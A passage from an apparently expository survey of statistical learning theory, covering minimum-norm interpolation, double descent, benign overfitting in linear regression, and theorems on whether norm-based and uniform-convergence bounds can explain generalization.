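squared norm = r²/g + s²/(g − 1).

The term r²(1 − 1/g) is the error from lost signal. The fit is a weighted sum of the n training inputs, so it can reproduce only the part of w* that lies in the space they span. This space has n of the p dimensions and a random orientation, so on average it contains a fraction n/p = 1/g of the squared length of w*, and the fit misses the rest.

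The term s²/(g − 1) comes from label noise. As in the random feature model, label errors add s² times a sum of reciprocal eigenvalues to the expected squared norm. Here the eigenvalues are those of XXᵀ. When p is only slightly larger than n, some combinations of the training inputs nearly cancel, so XXᵀ has eigenvalues close to zero and fitting the errors requires very large weights. With more coordinates, the near-cancellations disappear, and the sum tends to 1/(g − 1). The same term appears in both formulas because, with isotropic data, the excess risk equals the squared length of the error in the weights.

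Below the threshold the model generally can't fit noisy data exactly, and the method reduces to ordinary least squares. It loses no signal. Its excess risk is s²g/(1 − g), and its squared norm is r² plus the same amount. With r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, the formulas give:

| g = p/n | Lost signal | Effect of noise | Excess risk | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
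| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.985 | 0.025 |

The norm and the error spike at the same place because both contain the same noise term. Near the threshold, anything that shrinks this term lowers both sharply. Beyond g = 2, however, the norm falls while the error rises. Between g = 2 and g = 50, the squared norm falls by a factor of 30 and the error rises from 0.75 to 0.985. The fit with the smallest norm in the table is therefore only slightly better than a model that always predicts zero, which has an error of 1.

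If the signal is stronger than the noise, the error above the threshold is lowest at g = r/(r − s). Otherwise, at every g above the threshold, the minimum-norm exact fit has higher error than predicting zero.

The table can also be read from the bottom up, as a model of fixed size trained on increasing amounts of data. Its error falls from 0.985 to 0.75, rises to 2.59 as n approaches p, and falls again once n exceeds p, so extra data can increase the error near the threshold.

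A well-chosen penalty on the squared norm removes the peak. With the best penalty strength, the excess risk is 0.43 at g = 1.1 and 0.64 at g = 2. Hastie and colleagues show that for isotropic data the best penalty gives lower risk than the exact fit at every g. Fitting the noise exactly therefore never helps in this model, and it greatly increases the risk near the threshold.

### When more features keep helping

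Large networks often improve as they grow, but the isotropic model does not reproduce this improvement beyond g = 2. Hastie and colleagues found two variants that reproduce it more closely.

In one, the labels also depend on features that the model doesn't have, and adding features reduces the share of the signal it misses. Suppose that share is 1/(1 + g), with r² and s² as before. Then no model below the threshold beats predicting zero. The error is lowest at about g = 6, where it is 0.94, and slowly rises towards 1 after that. The best model is now overparameterized, though only slightly better than predicting zero.

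In the other variant, every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, and the labels depend only on those variables. Extra features average out the noise, so the error keeps falling as g grows, and for very large g, adding a penalty of any size does not improve on the exact fit. This variant differs from the isotropic model in that the signal lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most, whereas isotropic inputs vary equally in every direction.

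### How weak directions absorb noise

With isotropic data, the minimum-norm fit either loses the signal or fits the noise in a way that harms prediction. It can avoid both problems when the data vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out which data make overfitting benign for this fit.

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions in which the inputs vary without correlation. Two effective ranks describe what remains after removing the k strongest directions:

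r(k) = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)/λₖ₊₁,

R(k) = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)²/(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

If m directions of equal variance remain, both ranks equal m. If one of the remaining directions dominates, both are close to 1.

Now let k* be the smallest k for which r(k) is at least bn, where b is a constant. If k* exceeds a certain fixed fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times s², so overfitting is not benign. Otherwise, when r(0) is at most n, the excess risk is with high probability at most a constant times

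‖w*‖²λ₁√(r(0)/n) + s²(k*/n + n/R(k*)).

The part with s² is also a lower bound on the expected excess risk, up to constants, so the theorem captures the effect of noise accurately.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1, and a million weak directions with variance 0.0001. The true weights use only the strong directions. The weak variances add up to 100, so r(0) = 110, k* = 10 and R(k*) = 1,000,000. The noise part is s²(0.01 + 0.001), or about 1% of the noise variance.

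The weak part of each training input has a squared length of about 100, while the weak parts of two different inputs have an inner product of about 0.1. Because these parts are nearly perpendicular, the solution can use each one to fit the label error of its own example. To fit an error of 1, it adds a hundredth of that input's weak part to the weights. This changes the prediction for that input by 1 and the prediction for any other input by about 0.001. The prediction for a new input includes a thousand such changes with random signs, which add up to about 0.03. Squaring this gives about 0.001, which is n/R(k*). The remaining 0.01 is k*/n, the usual error from estimating ten strong weights from a thousand noisy examples.

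The fit preserves most of the signal because using the weak directions to fit label errors increases the norm, so the fit uses the strong directions first. The weak directions act like a penalty of 100 on the squared strong weights, compared with about 1,000 for the data. This multiplies each strong weight by 1,000/1,100, giving an error of 0.8% of ‖w*‖². The general theorem gives a much looser bound of 33%, before constants.

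Isotropic data have r(0) = R(0) = p, which is far above n when g is large. The large R(0) meets the condition on noise, but the large r(0) violates the condition on signal.

### What the norm and the covariance each contribute

Minimizing the norm selects a good exact fit from among many bad ones. Suppose a fit has the true strong weights but fits the label noise using only 2,000 of the million weak directions. The isotropic formula with g = 2 applies to those directions, so the noise adds about s² to the error, a thousand times as much as when it is spread over all the weak directions. It also adds 10,000s² to the squared norm, compared with 10s² when it is spread over all of them, so minimizing the norm rules out this worse fit.

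But only the covariance, the pattern of variances λ₁, λ₂, …, determines whether the selected fit is accurate. In the example, the label errors fitted using weak directions add 10s² to the squared norm but only 0.001s² to the error. In the isotropic model, noise adds the same amount to both. A squared norm of 10 could therefore occur with a large error or a negligible one, which is a problem for uniform convergence bounds based on the norm.

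The norm does not have to be exactly minimal either. The example has many weak directions that affect no training prediction. Adding 10s² to the squared norm in those directions doubles the part due to noise but raises the error by only another 0.001s².

For Gaussian inputs, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) bounds the norm of the fit by ‖w*‖ plus a noise term. For the l2 norm, that term is roughly s√n divided by the square root of the total weak variance. In the example it is 3.2s, which agrees with a squared norm of 10s². The noise term grows with the sample size, although the error does not.

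In infinitely many dimensions, overfitting is benign for few covariances. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the k-th variance is 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1, which means the variances must decrease barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. Overfitting is benign for many more covariances in finite dimensions. For example, if the variances decrease exponentially and each of p directions also receives the same small extra variance, overfitting is benign when p is much larger than n and the total extra variance is much smaller than n, but not exponentially smaller. They regard this second situation as more typical.

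### Plotting the error against the norm

If the norm measures complexity better than the number of parameters does, plotting the error against the norm should give a simpler curve. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates this curve for linear and random-feature models, and checks the random-feature results in simulations with 100 training examples.

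For random features, they found no double descent when the error is plotted against the norm. Below the interpolation threshold, adding features increases the norm, and the error follows a U shape, falling while the extra features help to approximate the target and rising as the model approaches the threshold. Above the threshold, adding features reduces both the norm and the error, and the relation between them is nearly linear. At the same norm, a model above the threshold had lower error than one below it.

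The straight line follows from the formula for the norm. Above the threshold, the squared norm is p/(p − n) times a quantity that doesn't depend on the number of features p, and the excess risk is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the squared norm. At p = 1.1n, the squared norm is 11 times its limit for large p. It is twice that limit at p = 2n and only 2% above it at p = 50n. For data whose variances follow a power law, the error just below the threshold follows a line with the same slope but a higher intercept, so the larger model has lower error at equal norm.

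The isotropic table looks quite different. Writing N for the squared norm, Wang, Chen and colleagues derive

excess risk = N − r² below the threshold,

excess risk = √((N − r² + s²)² + 4r²s²) − s² above it.

The curve above the threshold is a hyperbola with its lowest point at N = r² − s², or 0.75 in the table. To the left of that point, a smaller norm means a larger error. The comparison at equal norm is also reversed at N = 1.25, where models below the threshold have an error of 0.25 and models above it have an error of 0.87. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the advantage of overparameterization as general, but their isotropic formula contradicts this.

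In the isotropic table, the true function depends on more inputs as p grows, so the same number of examples reveals a smaller share of w*. But in a random feature model, the true function stays fixed, and the extra features only add ways to represent it.

In a case that combines the two, the number of true inputs is fixed at 2n, r² = 1, s² = 0.25, and the model receives p random mixtures of those inputs. The formulas of Wang, Chen and colleagues give 0.75 × p/(p − n) for both the excess risk and the squared norm. This value is 8.25 at p = 1.1n, 1.5 at p = 2n and 0.77 at p = 50n. It approaches 0.75, the value in the table for a direct fit to the inputs at g = 2. Here a smaller norm does mean a smaller error, because the fit loses no further signal as p grows.

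Penalizing the weights can reverse the relation between norm and error. With isotropic data and the best penalty, the excess risk equals r² − N. At g = 2, the excess risk is 0.64 and the squared norm is 0.36. With more data, the norm rises and the error falls because the model recovers more of the true weights. A large norm can therefore reflect either stored noise or recovered signal. Wang, Chen and colleagues do not claim that the l2 norm is the best measure of a model's capacity.

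### Exact fits with other norms

The minimum-l2 fit does badly at g = 50 because it spreads the signal over all coordinates. If the true function depends on only a few coordinates, the l1 norm is a natural alternative. Without noise, the minimum-l1 fit can recover such sparse weights exactly.

With noise, the l1 fit still learns, but slowly. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, proved that for isotropic Gaussian inputs and sufficiently sparse true weights, its excess risk is close to

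s²/ln(p/n)

when p is much larger than n, though not exponentially larger. An earlier conjecture had held that the error would not vanish at all.

The table's last row illustrates the trade-off. Suppose g = 50, s² = 0.25, and the true weights are either (1, 0, …, 0) or all zero.

| True weights | Error of the minimum-l2 fit | Error of the minimum-l1 fit |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | 0.985 | 0.064 |
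| All zero | 0.005 | 0.064 |

The l1 fit's error is about 15 times smaller than the l2 fit's when there is a sparse signal, but more than 12 times larger when there is only noise. The l1 fit has at most n nonzero weights, so it concentrates the noise on few coordinates, while the l2 fit spreads it over all of them. Adding parameters helps the l1 fit very little, since halving its error requires squaring p/n, from 50 to 2,500. Replacing the exact fit with an l1-penalized one helps much more. For one nonzero weight, the penalized fit's error is of order s²(ln p)/n. With 400 examples and 20,000 parameters this is 0.006, ignoring constants, or about a tenth of the exact fit's error.

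A norm between l1 and l2 can do better than either. The l_q norm of w is (|w₁|^q + … + |wₚ|^q)^(1/q). Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, studied it for q between 1 and 2, with isotropic Gaussian inputs and a single nonzero true weight. When the noise variance is about 1, the error is of the same order as the larger of

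p^(2q−2)/n^q and n/p,

up to constants that depend on q. The expression p^(2q−2)/n^q measures how much the fit shrinks the true weight, and n/p measures the effect of noise. No exact fit of any kind can have an error below the order of n/p.

With p = n² and q = 1.1, the error falls as n^(−0.7). With q = 1.05 it falls as n^(−0.85), close to the best possible rate of about 1/n. The l1 error falls only as 1/ln n, and the l2 error doesn't fall at all. The constant in the upper bound grows exponentially with q/(q − 1), which is 11 at q = 1.1, so the theorem can't be used to identify the best q for a given dataset. But Donhauser and colleagues found that intermediate values of q beat both extremes on synthetic and real data. They conclude that a strong preference for the right structure makes an exact fit more sensitive to noise, so a moderate preference works best.

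These proofs rely heavily on Gaussian inputs. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) removed this assumption for every q above 1, including q = ∞, where the norm is the size of the largest weight. They still require independent coordinates without heavy tails. They prove that, with enough weak coordinates, the l_q norm needed to fit the leftover label errors is nearly proportional to the Euclidean length of those errors, whatever the value of q. Minimizing the l_q norm then amounts to ordinary least squares on the strong coordinates.

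For q below 2, their theorem requires far more than n^(q/(2q−2)) weak coordinates. With n = 1,000 examples, this threshold is about 32,000 for q = 1.5 and about 3 × 10¹⁶ for q = 1.1. The theorem also limits the variance of those coordinates, since otherwise the fit would lose the signal.

The result fails at q = 1. Barzilai and Shamir prove that for inputs whose coordinates take two values of equal size and opposite sign, and for suitable noise, the excess risk of the l1 fit is at least of order s² ln n with constant probability, so it grows with more data. In simulations by Wang, Donhauser and Yang with two-valued inputs and 400 examples, however, the error followed s²/ln(p/n). The two findings are compatible because the theorem requires a particular kind of noise, but they show that the low error of the l1 fit depends on details of the data that the norm does not reflect.

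*Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* helps explain why Gaussian inputs are special. The p columns of X and their negatives are the corners of a solid in n-dimensional space, and the smallest l1 norm that fits the labels y is the factor by which this solid must expand to reach y. With Gaussian columns and p much larger than n, the solid resembles a ball, so all label errors of the same total length need about the same norm to fit. Kur and Pathak use this geometry to reprove the rate s²/ln(p/n) without the comparison theorems for Gaussian processes that earlier proofs needed. For a wide family of other norms, they also bound how far the minimum-norm fit shrinks the true weights, assuming isotropic Gaussian inputs and noise that is harder to fit than the signal.

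### Fixed features and learned features

These models most closely resemble very wide neural networks whose weights barely move during training, where the neural tangent kernel approximation holds. The features are then the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight at the start of training, and gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest l2 change in the weights.

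The formulas also extend somewhat to nonlinear features. Hastie and colleagues passed Gaussian inputs through a layer of random weights and a nonlinear function. For a suitable choice of function, the minimum-norm fit to the resulting features had the same limiting error as a fit to isotropic Gaussian inputs. The benign overfitting theorem is harder to extend because it assumes that the features are linear combinations of independent variables. Bartlett and colleagues point out that a wide network's features do not meet this assumption, and they also call the wide-network setting "somewhat unrealistic".

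The peak at the threshold, the most striking link between norm and error, may matter little for large networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. They suggest that regularization, including early stopping, removes it, much as the best weight penalty does in the isotropic model.

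A larger gap is that all these calculations hold the features fixed, while most networks learn them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) observes that theorems about networks that stay close to their starting weights may explain why training converges without explaining how features form. In the example with a million weak directions, if part of the true function lay along a typical weak direction, the minimum-norm fit would recover only about 0.1% of that part from 1,000 examples, even with perfect labels. A network that learns features could strengthen that direction during training, and the function would then need a smaller norm. The effective ranks would also change, because the covariance would depend partly on training and not only on the data, as it does in the linear theory.

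## Theorems on what norm bounds cannot explain, and the replies

In the linear example with a million weak directions, fitting the label noise added 10s² to the squared norm but only 0.001s² to the error. A bound that grows with the norm greatly overestimates the error of such a fit. Between 2018 and 2023, several groups studied whether a better proof could repair such bounds. Some of their theorems concern norms, while others concern uniform convergence, the proof technique behind most norm bounds.

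### Kernel fits on noisy labels

*To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) studies exact fits by kernel methods. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and falls smoothly towards 0 as they move apart. The minimum-norm exact fit's prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs.

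Their theorem concerns Gaussian kernels and labels of +1 and −1 that the inputs do not fully determine. Take any function that classifies all n training examples correctly, and a fixed share of them with a fixed margin. With high probability its norm is at least

A exp(B n^(1/d)),

where d is the number of input coordinates and A and B are positive constants.

The proof uses a generalization bound to derive a lower bound on the norm. Because the labels are noisy, every function has a population loss above some positive constant, so a function that fits the training labels perfectly has a gap between population and training loss of at least that constant. For functions with norm at most R, the gap is at most of order √((log R)^d/n), apart from a term that can be made small. These two bounds are compatible only if (log R)^d is at least of order n, so R must be at least exponential in n^(1/d).

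Most bounds for kernel methods contain a power of the norm divided by a power of n, so they go to infinity as the training set grows. A few depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but Belkin and colleagues point out that these bounds have an accuracy parameter that prevents them from applying to exact fits.

The guaranteed growth is slow when inputs have many coordinates. With 10,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 100 for two coordinates but only 1.01 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. So for images, the theorem guarantees that the norm eventually diverges but not that it grows quickly at practical sample sizes, and the experiments are the stronger evidence.

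In one experiment, the first of 50 coordinates separated two classes almost perfectly. Randomizing 1% of the labels raised the norm of the fit more than tenfold, but the test error stayed close to the lowest possible value. On MNIST, 1% label noise also raised the norm considerably, but on TIMIT, a speech dataset whose labels are already uncertain, even 10% made little difference. On both datasets, test error rose roughly in line with the added noise.

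The fits' accuracy stayed well above chance even when Belkin and colleagues randomized 80% of the MNIST labels. At that noise level the lowest possible error is about 72%, and guessing gives 90%. A bound would have to fall between these two numbers to be informative, so even a modest constant factor would make it useless.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the good results to the kinds of function that minimizing the norm selects, but argue that explaining those results requires a theory that does not rely on norm-based bounds.

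### Weight norms that grow with the training set

Networks can show a similar problem without added label noise. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent with one example per step and stopped when the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. Using the same stopping rule throughout makes the norms comparable across sample sizes.

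| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | 2.7 times smaller |
| Distance from the starting weights | At least n^0.4 | At least 2.5 times larger |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | n | 10 times larger |
| Two spectral-norm bounds | At least n^0.68 | At least 4.8 times larger |

One of the two bounds is from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and the other is a PAC-Bayes bound with a similar form. Both multiply the product of spectral norms by a distance from the starting weights, measured relative to each layer's spectral norm, and divide by √n. If the five layers share the growth equally, each spectral norm grows as n^0.2, so their product grows as n, and the relative distance also grows as n^0.2. The bounds should then grow as n^(1 + 0.2 − 0.5) = n^0.7, close to the measured rate.

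Bounds based on parameter counts fall as 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Replacing the parameter count with norms made the bounds depend less on the network's size but introduced quantities that grow with n.

Nagarajan and Kolter also looked for a better reference point than the starting weights. If all networks trained from the same start ended near some common point, a bound could use the distance from that point. But the distance between two networks trained on independent samples grew in much the same way. The distance from the starting weights also grew under squared loss, so cross-entropy's tendency to keep enlarging the weights is not the only cause. But the bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth in the table depends partly on the training settings.

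### An accurate classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence itself. Their main example is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is a random Gaussian vector with a squared length of about 32. The algorithm starts from zero and takes one gradient step for each example, which gives

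w = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ.

Suppose n = 10,000 and D = 10 million. For a new input, the signal coordinates contribute 4 to the score of the correct class. The new input's noise part is nearly perpendicular to the noise parts of the training inputs, so it contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier is therefore wrong on about 0.004% of new inputs. On a training input, the score is about 36, because w contains that input's own noise part, which adds 32 to the 4 from the signal.

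If we flip the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set and leave the signal coordinates and labels unchanged, the score of the correct class becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier misclassifies all 10,000 flipped examples. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped dataset was as likely to occur as the original.

A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small share δ of datasets, but on the rest it must hold for every function in the class. Nagarajan and Kolter make the class as small as possible by including only the classifiers that the algorithm produces from the remaining datasets. If δ is at most 1/4, a random dataset and its flipped version are both among the remaining datasets with probability at least 1/2. For such a pair, the classifier trained on the original has a population risk near 0 but a loss of 1 on the flipped dataset, so the bound must be close to 1.

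They prove that for any ε > 0 and a large enough number of noise coordinates, the generalization gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, while the tightest bound of this kind is at least 1 − ε. The bound stays large even though the flipped dataset is bad for only one particular classifier, because every classifier has its own bad dataset and the bound can exclude only one collection of datasets for the whole class.

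Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. To build the bad dataset, they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The trained network misclassified all of these points, even when there were 60,000. They conjecture that training produces decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny fluctuations near the training points, and that new inputs almost never land in these fluctuations.

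The theorem applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the absolute difference between population risk and training loss. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, observe that it relies on a good classifier performing badly on some dataset. A guarantee of accuracy only has to rule out a bad classifier that performs well on the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge the restriction, but reply that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes bounds, are two-sided in practice. They also say that uniform convergence might still work for training with explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

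### The norm ball with many junk features

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) asked the same question about the minimum-norm fit in linear regression in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. Their inputs have a fixed number of signal features with variance 1 and a very large number of junk features whose variances add up to λ. The labels depend only on the signal features and on noise with variance σ².

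Like the weak directions in the earlier example, the junk features absorb the label errors and act as a penalty of λ on the squared signal weights. If λ grows with n but more slowly than n, the population risk tends to σ², the lowest possible value, and the squared norm is close to σ²n/λ.

The training loss is zero, so the generalization gap also tends to σ². To prove that overfitting is benign, a bound must therefore tend to exactly σ². A bound of 2σ² would allow an avoidable error as large as the noise.

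With σ² = 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 100, the squared weight norm is about 100 and so is the squared input norm. Their product divided by n is

100 × 100/10,000 = 1,

which is the noise level. The norm therefore has the right size for an accurate bound. The usual proof spoils this, because it takes the square root of the ratio as the Rademacher complexity and multiplies it by the slope of the squared loss. That slope depends on the largest label and prediction, which grow without limit as n increases.

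A sharper proof cannot help if it still covers every weight vector whose norm is no larger than the fit's. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest absolute gap in this norm ball goes to infinity at a rate of at least √(n/λ), which is 10 for these numbers.

We can construct a vector with a gap of about this size when the true weights are zero. We give one signal feature a weight of 7.1 and choose junk weights, also with a combined norm of 7.1, that cancel as much of its contribution as possible on the training inputs. They cancel about a tenth of it on those inputs and none on new ones, so the training loss is about 41.5 and the population risk about 51. The vector has the same norm as the minimum-norm fit but fits the training data very badly.

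Zhou and colleagues then narrow the class to the algorithm's typical outputs, as Nagarajan and Kolter did. The argument is shortest without signal features, when the labels y are pure noise. Changing the inputs from X to −X gives an equally likely dataset. An exact fit w̃ to the changed dataset satisfies −Xw̃ = y, so on the original inputs it predicts −y. Its average squared loss there is

‖−y − y‖²/n = 4‖y‖²/n ≈ 4σ².

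Its population risk is about σ², so the absolute difference is 3σ². With signal features, flipping only the junk features gives the same result. Every two-sided bound must therefore be at least 3σ² in the limit, while the true gap is σ².

This lower bound holds for any exact-fitting method that reaches the best possible risk and whose signal weights do not change when the junk features change sign. The minimum-l1 fit and the exact fit closest to the true weights also have this symmetry.

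### Considering only exact fits

Both failures involve models that do not fit the dataset on which the bound evaluates them. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors with zero training loss. They prove that, among exact fits with at most α times the minimum norm, the worst population risk tends to

α²σ².

For the minimum-norm fit, α = 1 and the bound is σ². An exact fit with a norm 10% above the minimum has risk at most 1.21σ² in the limit.

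The earlier numbers help explain the formula. Any other exact fit differs from the minimum-norm fit by a vector v with Xv = 0. This vector changes predictions on new inputs only if it puts weight on a signal feature, and junk weights must then cancel that feature's contribution on every training input. Cancelling a signal weight of 0.1 requires junk weights with a combined norm of about 1, so each unit of extra squared norm adds at most about 0.1² = 0.01 to the risk. A norm 10% above the minimum allows 21 extra units of squared norm, so the risk can rise by 0.21.

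Since the 1980s, learning theorists have used bounds that apply only to predictors with zero training loss, but they used them for noiseless problems, where constants matter less. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari proved a general bound in 2010 that contains the same ratio of norms. Zhou and colleagues give its constant as 200,000 (log n)³, which would raise the value of 1 to about 156 million.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues extended the result to other norms and covariances in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*. They measure a set of weight vectors by its Gaussian width, which is the average over H of the largest |s·H| for any s in the set, where H is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Gaussian width resembles Rademacher complexity, but it uses one random number per coordinate instead of one per example.

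For Gaussian inputs, a comparison theorem lets them replace the random matrix X with two random vectors. The condition that w fits the data exactly then implies, up to small errors,

population risk of w ≤ (H·v)²/n,

where v is w − w* with each direction multiplied by the standard deviation of the inputs in that direction. Taking the largest value over a set of weight vectors gives its squared width divided by n. For all exact fits with ‖w‖₂ ≤ B, this becomes

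population risk ≤ (1 + a small correction) × B² × (average squared input norm)/n.

The leading constant is 1, as the proof requires. To choose B, they use their limit on the norm of the fit, which is ‖w*‖ plus a noise term. In the junk-feature model, this gives a risk of at most about

(σ + ‖w*‖√(λ/n))².

With ‖w*‖ = 1, the value is 1.21 for 10,000 examples and 1.02 for a million. A norm bound can therefore prove that overfitting is benign, under conditions slightly more general than those of Bartlett, Long and colleagues. Because the bound covers every low-norm exact fit, it also supports the view that the norm matters rather than some other property of the minimum-norm solution.

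The correction is small only for large samples. The proof guarantees that its constant is at most 66, but if it were 66, a problem with ten signal features would need about 123,000 examples before the theorem applied at 99% confidence. The conditions are far harder to meet for the minimum-l1 fit, because the logarithm of the number of features must be much larger than n. The proofs also require Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues expect similar bounds to hold for other data, and describe extending them to deep networks as an open challenge.

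### Bounds that use only the trained model

Bartlett and Long prove that a bound on the excess risk of the minimum-norm linear fit must sometimes be very loose if it depends only on the trained weights, the sample size and the confidence level. The theorem assumes that the bound holds for a broad family of distributions without heavy tails, and that it never rises by more than a constant factor when the sample grows to at most twice its size. For some Gaussian inputs, the excess risk falls as 1/√n, but for most sample sizes any such bound stays above a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

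The proof compares two sources of data. The first draws inputs from a continuous distribution, so no input occurs twice. The second draws a pool of 2n inputs from that distribution, then picks both training and new inputs from the pool with replacement. After about 1.39n training picks, half of the pool has appeared in the training set, and about 35% of the pool has appeared exactly once.

For an input that appeared once, the fit reproduces a single noisy label. A new label for the same input has an independent error, so the expected squared loss is 2σ² instead of σ². A new input drawn from the pool is one of these inputs 35% of the time, so the excess risk is at least 0.35σ², however large n is.

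The minimum-norm fit depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label of each. Once repeated inputs are merged, the pooled data have the same distribution as about n examples from a continuous source with suitably averaged label noise. The trained weights and their norm therefore have the same distribution for both sources. A bound that is valid for the pool must be large there, so it must also be large for the continuous source, where the excess risk is close to zero.

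This theorem applies to any quantity computed from the weights alone, including norms. Koehler and colleagues reply that the bounds it covers cannot use the training loss. In the pool, repeated inputs have conflicting labels, so no weight vector fits them all and the training loss is positive. A bound that covers only exact fits need not hold there. Their own bound also uses the average squared length of the inputs and assumes a Gaussian distribution, neither of which can be determined from the trained weights.

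*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) lets the bound depend on the whole training set as well as the learned function. It also sets a stricter requirement, called uniform tightness, that the bound be close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a class of functions can label d inputs in every possible way, and the training set has at most d/2 examples, any estimate of the error is wrong by at least about 1/8 for a large share of algorithms and distributions.

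For example, suppose 20,000 images have random but fixed labels, and a classifier fits the labels of 10,000 of them. The classifier may come from an algorithm that always outputs the same function, which happens to match every label, so its error over all 20,000 images is 0. It may instead come from an algorithm that fills in the other 10,000 labels at random and gets half of them wrong, so its error is 25%. The training set and the classifier look the same in both cases, because the true labels were random too. The estimate that minimizes the worst-case mistake is 12.5%, which is off by 12.5 percentage points in either case.

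Gastpar and colleagues argue that the result covers bounds based on path norms and Frobenius norms, but acknowledge that others may disagree. The bounds it covers remain valid and can be tight for a particular network and dataset, but they cannot be tight in general without assumptions about the data or the algorithm. The theorem of E and colleagues already contains such an assumption, since its guarantee is useful only if the true function has a small norm.

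Knowing the algorithm does not always make a tight error estimate possible. Gastpar and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns certain tasks well cannot have a tight error estimate across a wider set of tasks. One case uses linear functions in arithmetic modulo 11, where a wrong function disagrees with the true one on 10/11 of the inputs. For algorithms that favour a suitable subset of these functions, no estimate comes within about 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time, while choosing between 0 and 10/11 by coin toss succeeds 50% of the time.

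### Analysing a nearby model

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep two-sided uniform convergence but apply it to a different model, called a surrogate. For any surrogate u, the gap of the trained model ŵ is the sum of three differences:

1. the population risk of ŵ minus that of u
2. the population risk of u minus its training loss
3. the training loss of u minus that of ŵ.

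The proof needs uniform convergence only to bound the difference between the surrogate's risk and its training loss. For linear regression, Negrea and colleagues use as the surrogate the minimum-norm fit to the training data with the label noise removed. This fit appears only in the proof.

In the junk-feature example, with ten signal features and ‖w*‖ = 1, the three differences average about 0.001, 0.0001 and 1, which add up to the trained model's risk of about 1.001. The surrogate doesn't fit the label errors, so its training loss is about 1, which accounts for nearly the whole gap. Flipping the junk features no longer causes a failure, because the surrogate has not stored label errors in them.

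Negrea and colleagues prove that uniform convergence holds for this surrogate under the benign overfitting conditions of Bartlett, Long and colleagues, provided the signal strength stays bounded. They originally claimed this under slightly weaker conditions but corrected the claim after Alexander Tsigler found an error. For the minimum-norm fit itself, they prove that two-sided bounds cannot settle at or below 1.5σ², a weaker version of the 3σ² result.

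Their other example is a classifier with no weights and therefore no norm. Its inputs are strings of 100 bits, and it is wrong only on a string that is absent from the training set while its exact opposite is present. With 10,000 training strings its error is negligible, but it almost certainly gets every example wrong in a copy of the training set with every bit and label flipped, so uniform convergence fails. The surrogate replaces some bits of each training string with random ones. With 25 replaced bits, the bound of Negrea and colleagues limits the expected error to about 0.4%.

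The surrogate approach gives the norm a smaller role. Koehler and colleagues object that it does not identify low norm as the reason for good generalization and makes no prediction about other low-norm exact fits. The approach also depends on finding a suitable surrogate, which is harder for a deep network than for linear regression. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that such positive results need "either a surrogate predictor, or a restricted problem setting", and that tight bounds for modern networks on real data are still missing.

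### Which results count against norms

The sign-flip theorems show a limit of two-sided uniform convergence rather than of norms, because they apply to any class that contains the algorithm's typical outputs, whether or not a norm defines it. The infinite gap over the norm ball does concern norms, but it disappears when the bound covers only predictors that fit the training data exactly.

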